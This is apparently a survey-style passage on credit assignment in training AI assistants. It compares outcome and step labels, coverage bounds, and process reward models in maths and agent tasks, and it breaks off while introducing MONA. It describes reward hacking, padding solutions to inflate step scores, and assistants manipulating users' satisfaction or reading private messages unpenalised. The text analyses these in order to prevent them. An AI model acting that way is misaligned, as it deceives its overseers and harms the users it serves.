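Results give no guidance when all attempts at a task end the same way. Many training methods score an attempt by comparing it with a group of other attempts at the same task, so if all eight fail, they all get the same score. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *My FAULT* that 59% to 64% of the groups in their early runs on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, contained only successes or only failures. Even in mixed groups, an assistant that judges steps by results alone learns to avoid useful exploration that happened to end in failure. *TRIAGE* (2026) addresses that problem by having a language model label the role of each step.

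Zhu and colleagues' method, FAULT, adds a diagnosis to the results. After each attempt, the model being trained lists its own errors, giving the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards entries whose quotation does not match. A statistical fit then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and weights each type of error by how strongly it is associated with failure. The steps cited in the diagnosis share a penalty based on these weights. The model's diagnosis therefore determines which steps are penalized, while the results only help determine the size of the penalty.

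To test whether FAULT blames the right step, Zhu and colleagues used a separate language model, Qwen3.8-Max, to judge 300 failed attempts. In each, it marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would most likely have led to success. The step that FAULT penalised most matched the judge's exactly in 82 attempts (27%). GiGPO, which compares the results of attempts that pass through the same situation, matched the judge in 21 attempts and usually put the most blame several steps too late.

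The researchers also ranked the steps of each attempt by penalty and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the judge's step, allowing an error of one step. A perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT clearly agrees with the judge more than chance, but most of its heaviest penalties fall on other steps.

How well this comparison identifies the true causes of failure depends on the judge, which is also a language model reading the record. Two language models may both mistake a conspicuous error for the decisive one, so their agreement can overstate how often the blame is right. When they disagree, either could be wrong. The comparison also favours FAULT over GiGPO, because GiGPO, unlike the judge, never reads an attempt for errors.

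Human specialists might judge better, but they too would be guessing what would have happened if the step had been corrected. The definition of the decisive step describes an experiment that someone could run by restoring the situation before the step, correcting the step and finishing the task many times. A sample of these reruns would test both FAULT and the judge.

Better performance after training doesn't prove that blame was assigned correctly, either. FAULT reached 91.0% on 134 unseen household tasks, and GiGPO reached 80.6% from the same starting model. When Zhu and colleagues kept the error weights fixed instead of refitting them to new results, and also removed a cap on the penalties, FAULT still reached 89.6%. Refitting the weights therefore seems to have added little, although the runs differed in other ways too.

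*ATTNSR* (2026) distributes an extra reward over earlier steps according to how much the model later attends to them, and makes that reward positive or negative depending on the result. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%, while simply giving later steps more of the reward reached 92.3%. The paper acknowledges that attention does not establish that a step caused the result, so step scores can evidently help an assistant learn without identifying causes correctly.

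### Conduct that leaves the result unchanged

Suppose the assistant finds the right date for the bridge whether or not it reads the person's private messages. She minds very much if it reads them, but she labels only the date, so her label is the same either way. A score based only on such labels and the record of the attempts must be the same for her as for someone who doesn't mind. Reading the messages has an advantage of zero, or a positive one if they contain a useful hint.

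Adding a diagnosis does not necessarily help. FAULT's diagnosing model might list the intrusion as an error, but if that type of error is not correlated with failure, the fit gives it a penalty of zero, just as it does for irrelevant complaints.

The scores can reflect the preference if the person labels the whole attempt and not just its result. In the running example, she gives the four attempts 7, 5, 3 and 1. A reference policy that chooses evenly has an expected return of 4. Checking therefore has an advantage of 2 and skipping −2, while a short answer has 1 and a long one −1. The gaps of 4 between checking and skipping and 2 between short and long answers match the true ones. But like the returns they come from, these scores don't show whether she values the check itself, so a developer who needs to know has to ask her about that step.

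## Working out how many labels are needed

Judging every step of a ten-step attempt takes ten labels, while judging only the outcome takes one. The saving in labels disappears if the learner needs many more attempts to learn from outcomes. The number of extra attempts depends mainly on how much the attempts in the data differ from those the trained assistant will make, and on whether an attempt's value is the sum of the values of its steps.

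### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage measures how well the collected data represent what a new policy would do. It compares probabilities under the new policy with probabilities under the policy that collected the data. Step coverage is the largest ratio for any single step, and trajectory coverage is the largest ratio for any complete trajectory:

C_step = max P_new(s, a) / P_data(s, a)

C_traj = max P_new(τ) / P_data(τ)

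A value of 1 is perfect for either, and higher values are worse.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the options left and right, and situations differ only by step number. The collecting policy chooses between the options with equal probability, while the new policy always goes left. The new policy is twice as likely to go left at any given step, so step coverage is 2. But the collecting policy goes left at all ten steps with probability only 1 in 1,024, so trajectory coverage is 1,024. With 50 steps, step coverage would still be 2, but trajectory coverage would exceed 10¹⁵.

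Step coverage is never worse than trajectory coverage. The ratio for a step is an average over the many trajectories that pass through it, so it can't exceed the largest ratio for a trajectory.

With step labels, step coverage is usually enough. If the fitted rewards have a small average error on the data, their average error is at most twice as large for a policy that takes each step at most twice as often as the data does. Outcome labels only make the totals accurate, so researchers commonly expected them to require more, namely trajectory coverage. In the example, "left ten times" makes up about a thousandth of the data, so its fitted total could be badly wrong without raising the average error much.

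### Why errors cannot keep cancelling

Jia and colleagues prove that step coverage is enough for outcome labels too. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If the learner fits step rewards to n labelled totals, its error in estimating any policy's expected return is at most a constant times

√(H³ · C_step · log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of candidate rewards and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. Squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the requirement. The formula can't give an absolute number of labels, because the constant is unspecified.

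The proof has to rule out large errors in the step rewards that cancel in the data but not in new attempts. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same situation, which has two possible continuations, C and D. A fitted reward overrates A and D by 3 and underrates B and C by 3, so the totals for "A, C" and "B, D" are correct. But the collecting policy chooses a continuation based only on the current situation, so it sometimes follows A with D, where the total is 6 too high, and B with C, where it is 6 too low. If all four combinations are equally common, the fitted totals don't match half of the labels.

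Potential shaping is the only kind of error that leaves all four totals correct, and it also cancels when a new policy combines openings and continuations in different proportions. The argument can fail in situations that the collecting policy rarely reaches, but the new policy reaches those situations at most C_step times as often as the collecting policy does.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the mean squared error of the totals grows by a factor of at most about H³ · C_step when the policy changes. In the ten-step example that factor is 2,000, which is larger than the trajectory coverage of 1,024. With 50 steps it is 250,000, while the trajectory coverage is more than 10¹⁵. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a tighter bound, in which the square of the new policy's average error is at most H · C_step times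 the mean squared error in the data. That factor is 20 in the ten-step example.

The error bound applies to one policy at a time, but training picks whichever policy scores highest under the fitted reward, so the data must cover every policy that training might pick. A pessimistic learner instead rates each policy by the lowest return it would earn under any reward that fits the data well, so the data only have to cover the best policy.

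On this evidence, outcome labels suffice up to a factor polynomial in H. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in the training methods. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the gap doesn't multiply with every added step. It doesn't rule out a gap of ten or a hundred times, which could decide which labels a project can afford.

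### When each situation contains the whole history

A language model adds one word at a time, and its situation is the entire text so far. By the last word, the situation contains nearly the whole trajectory, so step coverage is nearly the same as trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues note this limit when they discuss direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. In the coin-toss example, if the tenth situation recorded the nine earlier choices, step coverage would rise from 2 to 1,024, because the collecting policy would take ten left steps in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

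Even a modest change in policy compounds over a long text. If the new policy takes an option 60% of the time and the collecting policy took it 50% of the time, the ratio for one step is 1.2. For ten such steps it is about 6, and for a hundred it is about 80 million.

This doesn't favour step labels, because their guarantee also relies on step coverage. A narrower set of candidate rewards helps with either kind of label. Ren and Xie mention definitions of coverage that count only the differences the candidates can express. If the value of a source check doesn't depend on the wording that came before it, all source checks count as the same step, however many texts contain them. A learner can test this assumption about the person by showing her the same check in different texts.

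### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie determine how many outcome labels are needed, up to logarithmic factors. They assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and H, and write ε for the amount by which the learned policy may fall short of the best one. About H⁴ · C_step / ε² trajectories with outcome labels are enough, provided that the learner's candidates include the true reward and can represent the values the learner computes along the way. Ren and Xie also prove that some tasks with a step coverage of at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, whatever method the learner uses.

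For comparison, they cite an earlier proof that step labels can require on the order of H³/ε² trajectories. Outcome labels therefore require about H times as many trajectories, or roughly ten times as many in a ten-step task. But every trajectory with step labels takes H judgments, so the number of judgments is on the order of H⁴/ε² in both cases. If these worst cases are a fair guide, outcome labels save the judges work only if judging a whole attempt takes less effort than judging one step.

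The powers of H here can't be compared directly with those in Jia and colleagues' bound, because the returns have different scales. If the permitted loss ε is a fixed share of the highest possible return, such as 5%, then ε grows in proportion to H, and H⁴/ε² becomes H² divided by the square of that share.

Ren and Xie's hard task is a simple chain, with one situation at each step, two options and no randomness in the results. A rough calculation for this chain shows why the extra trajectories are needed. To lose at most ε in total, the learner can lose only about ε/H on each step, so it has to detect differences of that size between the two options. The number of labels needed is roughly the square of a label's typical error divided by the square of the difference. A step label can be wrong by at most 1, but a score for the whole attempt can be wrong by as much as H.

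The table gives the results for ten steps and a permitted loss of 0.5, which is 5% of the highest return. These results leave out a constant factor, so only their ratios are meaningful.

| Label | Typical error | Trajectories needed | With H = 10 and ε = 0.5 | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per step | 1 | H²/ε² | 400 | 4,000 |
| One overall score | 1 | H²/ε² | 400 | 400 |
| One overall score | √H | H³/ε² | 4,000 | 4,000 |
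| One overall score | H | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 | 40,000 |

A judge who scores a long attempt as precisely as a single step saves nine tenths of the judgments. If she adds up her impressions of the steps and makes an independent error on each, her total is typically off by about √H times her error on a single step, which removes the saving. If her overall score could fall almost anywhere on the scale, outcome labeling takes far more judgments than step labeling. On this chain, step labels need fewer trajectories than the H³/ε² in Ren and Xie's comparison, so that figure must come from a different kind of task. Their factor of H compares two worst cases, so the factor in a particular task can be larger or smaller.

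A related problem is training a model to check chains of reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis available as a preprint, claims that learning to check chains of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The claim covers only cases in which different models can reach the same answers through different steps. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on competition maths problems. However, the two bounds that the thesis combines depend on n in nearly the same way, so n largely cancels and they don't appear to yield the n/ln n ratio. That ratio is best treated as a conjecture until someone supplies a complete proof.

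### Comparisons and yes-or-no labels

Comparisons between whole attempts can replace scores, but they become less informative as the range of returns grows. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the worse attempt less than 1% of the time when the returns differ by 10, and about once in 22,000 comparisons when they differ by 20. Because mistakes are so rare, the learner can hardly distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 25.

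Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons therefore grows exponentially with the range of returns, and they attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model itself, not to their method of proof. Ren and Xie say their result for comparisons has the same leading dependence on H as their result for scores. That is true if the constants for the judge stay fixed, but one of them depends on the range of returns, which is H in their setting. At a sensitivity of 0.5, this constant raises the number of comparisons in their bound nearly 150-fold when the task grows from 10 steps to 20, in addition to the increase from the powers of H. These bounds are upper limits, so a given task may need far fewer comparisons. It still makes sense to compare attempts of similar quality, because the judge's choices between them vary enough to be informative.

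Asking for one label per segment is a compromise between step labels and outcome labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each attempt into m segments of equal length. When the judge gives a yes-or-no label for each segment, the bounds on the return lost during learning contain the factor exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the number of steps in an attempt and r is the largest reward for a step. For ten steps with rewards of up to 1 each, this factor is about 148 with one segment, 12 with two and 2.7 with five. When the judge instead gives the total reward for each segment, extra segments hardly help.

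*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast for larger tasks whose steps a learner can describe by a list of features. Splitting each long attempt into a few parts is therefore likely to help a good deal if the current label is a pass or fail for the whole attempt, but much less if it is already a precise total. The paper's bound is lowest when all segments have the same length, though it leaves open whether this comes from the problem or from the analysis.

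### A hidden direction

A learner that chooses its own attempts can often learn from outcome labels alone, too. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give a method that needs at most about H times as many attempts as methods with step labels. It works if some fixed dataset could, in principle, cover every policy the learner might consider. They also warn against fitting a reward first and then using it to decide what to explore. A learner that does this can get stuck repeating attempts that never produce the labels needed to correct its reward, so their method fits rewards and values together.

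Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome labels can be exponentially worse than step labels in a task with only two steps. The rewards are generalised linear, so each is a weighted sum of d features passed through a fixed curve. About d²/ε² attempts are enough with step labels, but with outcome labels alone, the number of attempts needed to come within 0.1 of the best return grows exponentially with d.

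For example, suppose the learner picks a direction in a space of d features, and x measures how well it matches a hidden direction that the person prefers, from −1 for the opposite to 1 for a perfect match. The first step's reward is x, plus a bonus of x − 0.5 if x is above 0.5. The second step's reward is −x. The step labels are 0.2 and −0.2 if x is 0.2, and −0.3 and 0.3 if x is −0.3, but the total is 0 in both cases.

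The step labels show how good the match is on every attempt. The label for the first step rises steadily with x, so the learner can work out the hidden direction from a moderate number of attempts. The total is 0 until the learner finds a direction that matches well, and with 100 features, only about one random direction in 20 million does.

This doesn't contradict the results on coverage. No dataset of reasonable size covers every direction, so the guarantee for outcome labels is too weak to be useful here. Step labels work despite poor coverage because the learner can extrapolate from one direction to another. Adding the two rewards together removes the pattern it would extrapolate from.

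### A lock with ten choices

Outcome labels can also fail when step coverage is excellent, if the value of an attempt isn't the sum of the values of its steps. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each with two positions, and opens only if all ten are right. An outcome label records only whether the lock opened, so a failed attempt rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations. If every step of a single attempt is marked right or wrong, the learner can open the lock by flipping the switches marked wrong.

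Ren and Xie prove a general version of this for tasks that succeed only if every step does. They count a success as 1 and suppose that a policy which may know nothing about the combination has collected n trajectories. For any method, there is a combination for which the expected loss is at least

¼ · (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

The learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories to get the loss below 1/8. This bound is 256 for ten switches and 262,144 for twenty. Step coverage is at most 2 and nothing is random, so neither poor step coverage nor chance explains the difficulty.

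The lock would be easy to solve if the outcome label were the number of correct switches. The learner could set the switches at random, then flip one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This would take ten attempts, the first setting and nine flips, because the original score then determines the last switch. Step labels that stop at the first mistake would also reveal the combination in ten attempts at most, because each attempt would identify at least one more switch to correct.

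A learner could still describe the lock with a sum by giving the whole reward to the last step. The last situation would then have to include the settings of the nine earlier switches, and step coverage would rise to 1,024, as it did in the text-generation example. The problem would still be difficult, but because of the coverage of the data rather than the way the steps combine.

Ren and Xie define a coefficient κ to measure how much information is lost when steps are combined into an outcome. For two candidate rewards, they add up the squared differences between the step rewards and divide the total by the squared difference between the predicted outcomes. κ is the largest value of this ratio for any pair. Suppose two lock combinations differ in all ten switches and the attempts are random. The step rewards then differ at every step, which gives a total of 10. If outcomes are sums, the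 average squared difference between them is also 10, so the ratio is 1. If the outcome is whether the lock opens, the outcomes differ in only 2 of 1,024 attempts, so the ratio is 5,120.

Ren and Xie show that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough for a learner if κ and a second coefficient, which measures how much information is lost in planning, are both moderate. Their theory assumes that the learner knows how the step rewards combine, but in practice it may have to learn this too.

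Few real tasks are as strict as the lock, although a criterion that works as a veto has the same all-or-nothing form. Ren and Xie point out that reward models for mathematics often treat a solution as correct only if every step is, but an assistant that notices a mistake can still repair it. The assistant's starting ability matters too. If it already gets each switch right 90% of the time, the lock opens in 35% of attempts, and the learner can compare successes with failures. At 50% per switch, the lock opens in only 0.1%.

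### Estimating the cost for a new task

These formulas omit constants and describe worst cases, so none of them gives the number of labels a particular project needs. A small pilot can show which formula is relevant.

1. Take some failed attempts, correct one step at a time, and ask for a new overall score after each correction. If the score rises every time, a sum is a reasonable description of the task. If it doesn't move until the last mistake is gone, the task is a lock.
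2. Count the successes. If a share p of attempts succeed, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is 300 attempts at a success rate of 1%. Where nearly all labels are the same, ask for graded scores or for labels on shorter segments.
3. Compare how often the data and a provisional policy take each step, describing situations only by what the person might care about. If the policy takes steps that the data lack, collect those steps before buying more labels of any kind. Repeat the comparison after training, because the policy will have changed.
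4. Have judges score the same attempts twice without seeing their earlier scores. If their overall scores vary little more than their step scores do, outcome labels are probably good value.
5. Label a few hundred attempts both ways, and fit rewards to subsets of increasing size. The error on new comparisons should roughly halve when the number of attempts quadruples. If it levels off early, the data probably lack coverage or the reward has the wrong form. The two curves also give an estimate of k, the number of trajectories with outcome labels that are worth as much as one with step labels.

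The last thing to find out is the price of each kind of label, since k alone doesn't show which is cheaper. Jia and colleagues note that step labels take substantial human effort, but the amount varies with the task, so the pilot should record how long judges spend on each kind. Let a be the cost of producing one attempt, o the cost of an outcome label and s the cost of a step label. Outcome labels are cheaper if

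k · (a + o) < a + H · s

Suppose an attempt has ten steps and costs $0.10 to produce, an outcome label costs $2, and each step label costs $1. A trajectory then costs $2.10 with an outcome label and $10.10 with step labels, so outcome labels are cheaper overall as long as k is below 4.8. If k is near 10 in the pilot, as Ren and Xie's comparison would suggest for ten steps, step labels are cheaper.

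If a program can check the results for free, a trajectory with an outcome label costs $0.10, and outcome labels are cheaper as long as k is below 101. This holds for most tasks in which the value of an attempt is a sum, but not for the lock, where one trajectory with step labels can replace several hundred random attempts.

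## Checking the choice against experiments

Theoretical results limit how many labels each kind of feedback could need, but a developer can't tell from them which kind will work better on a given task. Most direct comparisons use maths problems, because a program can check the answer while people judge the steps. Their results seem to conflict unless one separates a reward model's ability to pick a solution with the right answer from its ability to find the step that went wrong.

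### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, right answers reached through faulty reasoning. To find the faulty reasoning, two raters checked every step of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

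One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that ended with the correct answer. Another version imitated solutions written by people, which show every step. On the test problems, each version wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
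|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, although a final answer takes only 1 to 4 tokens (words or pieces of words) to write and a full solution takes hundreds. But the version trained on answers made reasoning errors 1.7 times as often. In one solution, it stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still concluded correctly that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

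The error rates for reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the version trained on answers, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions and at least one did in 31.7%; the 19.8% figure is the average of these two rates. Both raters marked only a quarter of the solutions that either marked as faulty. The imitating version had lower error rates by both measures, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

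The outcome reward model had learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores for individual steps unexpectedly agreed more often with the raters' step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. In the version that never saw a human solution, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when they trained with this reward model instead of a plain check of the answer.

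That result is encouraging for anyone who can collect only outcome labels, but it may depend on the subject. In school maths, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a label on the answer is a good guide to whether the reasoning was correct. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting that she is satisfied.

The process reward model hardly differed from the outcome reward model here. It had only 9,856 step labels, and the researchers initialized it from the trained outcome reward model, so its scores also depended on outcome labels.

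### Eighty times as many step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and about eighty times as many step labels. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model, because the model must have missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

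In the main test, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model's top-ranked solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 candidates for each, the process reward model chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

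This seems to contradict the earlier study, where the two kinds of reward model performed about equally. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. In their experiments, a small set of step labels worked about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and a larger set of step labels worked better.

However, the two reward models in the main test were trained on very different data. The outcome reward model had over ten times as many solutions, chosen at random and labelled by a program. The process reward model's solutions were chosen because it was likely to score them wrongly, and people labelled them after reading the working. Only 14% of these solutions reached the correct answer. The process reward model's lead could come from denser feedback, better labels or the amount of human work.

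To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the large process reward model took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, changing only the labels:

- **Step labels.** The large model marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- **Outcome labels from the large model.** It passed a solution only if it found no mistake in any step.
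- **Outcome labels from the answer.** A program passed every solution with the right final answer.

Each small model then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, followed by those trained on the large model's outcome labels and then those trained on the answer check.

The gap between the two kinds of outcome label shows how much harm solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning can do. The answer check passes these solutions, so the reward model learns to give high scores to their faulty steps. The gap between step labels and the large model's outcome labels has a different cause, because the large model supplied both. The two contain the same information about a sound solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a flawed one.

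So this experiment separates density from one aspect of label quality, although only for a simulated judge. It doesn't settle how much human work each kind of label takes, because it counts solutions, and a solution with step labels has more labels than one with a single verdict. Lightman and colleagues argue that the human effort would be similar, because someone who can't look up the answer has to search for the first mistake in either case. That is plausible for a proof. But where a program can check the answer without human work, a fair comparison would allow far more outcome labels than step labels. The simulated judge was also trained on 800,000 human step labels, so even its verdicts on whole solutions relied on that work.

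Mathematicians agree on what a valid step is, so these experiments measure how well a reward model reproduces a shared standard. People's preferences differ, and the experiments don't show how many labels a model would need to learn that one person cares about checked sources and another about short answers.

### Picking answers and finding mistakes

Few developers can pay for 800,000 judgments, so many turned to computed step scores, such as those from repeated continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025) describes a large-scale trial of this approach by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained process reward models on three kinds of label and tested each model in two ways.

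In the first test, a reward model chose among eight solutions to each problem, and a program graded the answer. The second test was ProcessBench, in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them, so a model can't do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one.

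| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models rank in opposite orders in the third and fourth columns. The differences in the third column are small, and a plain majority vote beat all three models with 66.2%. In the fourth column, where the differences are large, human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data.

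Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the first test's scoring, which gives a reward model credit for choosing solutions with right answers, however they were reached. A reward model that detects a mistake in such a solution will rank it lower and may lose a point. The researchers checked a sample of solutions with right answers by hand and found mistakes in many of them, more often on harder problems.

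Labelling steps by their continuations can also mark a correct step as bad, if the model that continues from it is too weak to reach the answer. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the model trained on such labels located the first mistake in 12% of the faulty solutions and wrongly found mistakes in nearly half of the correct ones. For the model trained on human labels, the figures were 30% and 14%, although its labels came only from easier problems.

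Part of this gap exists because the labels measure different things. Continuations measure whether a step makes success more likely, while the labels in ProcessBench and PRM800K record whether it is correct. Continuations may work better for a developer who wants to know how promising a half-finished solution is. The human labels also came from a different set of problems and solutions, so only the first two rows of the table directly compare labelling methods.

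To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team used the same filter for the reward models it eventually released. The larger one scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, against 38.9 for an outcome reward model of the same size, but the two were almost equal in the best-of-8 test, at 69.3% and 68.9%.

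Anyone who tests a reward model only by the answers it selects could therefore mistake an outcome reward model for a process reward model. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this had happened. Four publicly available process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang's team also tested how often reward models detected a mistake in solutions with right answers. Averaged over the four problem sets, every publicly available model from other teams detected the mistake in less than 30% of these solutions, while Qwen's own two models did so in 54% and 58%.

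### Why DeepSeek graded only answers

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that had learned to reason without any step scores. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a first version, R1-Zero, on maths, programming and logic problems. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final result and for using the required format, but the reasoning in between could take any form. During training, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

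The paper gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained heavily against a learned scorer learns to raise its score without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing power.

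Only the first two objections concern steps as such. DeepSeek-AI also chose not to use learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because it considered them open to hacking too. The choice was therefore as much between a program that checks results and a neural network that estimates quality as between outcomes and steps. The paper presents its objections as lessons from failed attempts, without a controlled comparison, and acknowledges that the same methods might work elsewhere.

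R1-Zero's training shows that outcome labels can be enough to produce very good results. However, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which did not affect the reward. For the final model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but people preferred the result. This reward applied to the process, and it avoided all three objections because a program could compute it by counting words.

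### Agents that use tools

Outcome labels carry less information on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a fifty-step task in only 0.5% of attempts, so nearly every label is "fail". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, finds that researchers commonly respond by adding some form of step score.

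*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The step scores come from fixed rules instead of a learned model. In question answering, for example, a program checks whether the evidence an agent cites can be traced to its source. A small model (Qwen3.5-4B) reached 57.73% accuracy when trained on final answers alone, and 60.18% when the step checks were added after the first 50 updates.

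The accuracy figure doesn't depend on the step checks, so it is a fair test of them. Chen and colleagues warn that without this independence, the step scores used in training and the measures used in evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent may then appear to improve only because it has learned to satisfy those assumptions.

Whether 2.45 points is a real gain depends on how much the result varies when the same training is repeated. If accuracy typically varied by 1 point from run to run, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 1.4 points, and a gap of 2.45 would be suggestive at best. With five runs of each method, the same average gap would be convincing. A fair comparison also gives both methods the same number of attempts and the same computing time, including time spent scoring steps.

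The model trained on final answers alone did nearly as well, so even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that outcome labels fail on such tasks.

The benefit may be larger where outcomes are rarer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes step scores from what happens right after an action, such as an error message, a passing test or a user's reply. A language model judges several times whether the action was good, bad or neutral, based on the action and what followed, and the majority judgment becomes the score. The paper reports that these scores are particularly valuable in long tasks. They also require no extra effort from users, because someone who repeats a question has already shown that the first answer didn't help.

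Such reactions are evidence about a person's preferences, but they can mislead. A user may thank an assistant for a confident answer and discover a week later that it was wrong. The learner would record the approval but might never observe the user's later disappointment.

### Training hard against each reward

A reward model that is good at choosing among sampled solutions can still fail when another model is trained to maximize its score. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions can make a given solution at most 1,860 times as likely as it was before, which limits the effect of the reward model's errors. Training has no such limit, so it can make a rare kind of solution common, including a kind that was missing from the reward model's training data and wrongly gets a high score.

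How an agent can exploit step scores depends partly on how the developer combines them. If the developer adds positive scores, the agent can gain by padding its solution with extra steps. Multiplying the scores penalizes length instead. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, ten steps score 0.60 and twenty score 0.36. Lightman and colleagues used the product and note that it is slightly biased against longer solutions. An agent trained on it could gain by merging steps or leaving out a useful check. Using the lowest step score removes most of this incentive, and it worked almost as well in their test, selecting correct answers 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the product.

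Normalising the scores doesn't prevent padding either. Suppose a program scores a solution by the share of its equations that are true. A solution with one true equation and one false one scores 50%. If the agent adds eight statements such as 2 + 2 = 4, the score rises to 90%, though the false equation is still there.

Plausible wording is harder to guard against, since it can fool people too. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution wrongly gives five ways for them to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour, and so a probability of 1/6. Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3. The process reward model accepted the mistake. Training against such a model would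 favour mistakes of this kind, because the model already penalises the obvious ones.

Outcome reward models have the same weakness. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome reward model became slightly worse at choosing solutions as the number of candidates increased, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rated too highly. The process reward model stayed reliable on the same problems.

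There is less evidence from actual training. Uesato and colleagues trained against both kinds of reward model for five rounds and saw no sign of hacking. The rate of wrong answers fell to about 13%, with faulty reasoning below 4%. But they kept whichever round gave the fewest wrong answers, which would hide any later decline. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that much longer training did lead to hacking. DeepSeek-AI therefore used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in that stage.

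A program that checks results is harder to fool than a learned model, but it doesn't check how an agent obtained them. The agent may also be able to influence the check. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that aims for the highest total user satisfaction over many conversations, and could steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its own and the assistant learns only from that rating, changing the user's later preferences doesn't increase the assistant's reward.

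### Approval given in advance

That argument requires more than a score for each step. An agent that maximises the sum of its step scores still has a reason to use one step to raise the scores of later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this reason. In ordinary training, the agent chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected rewards on all later steps

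With MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, it maximises only

reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

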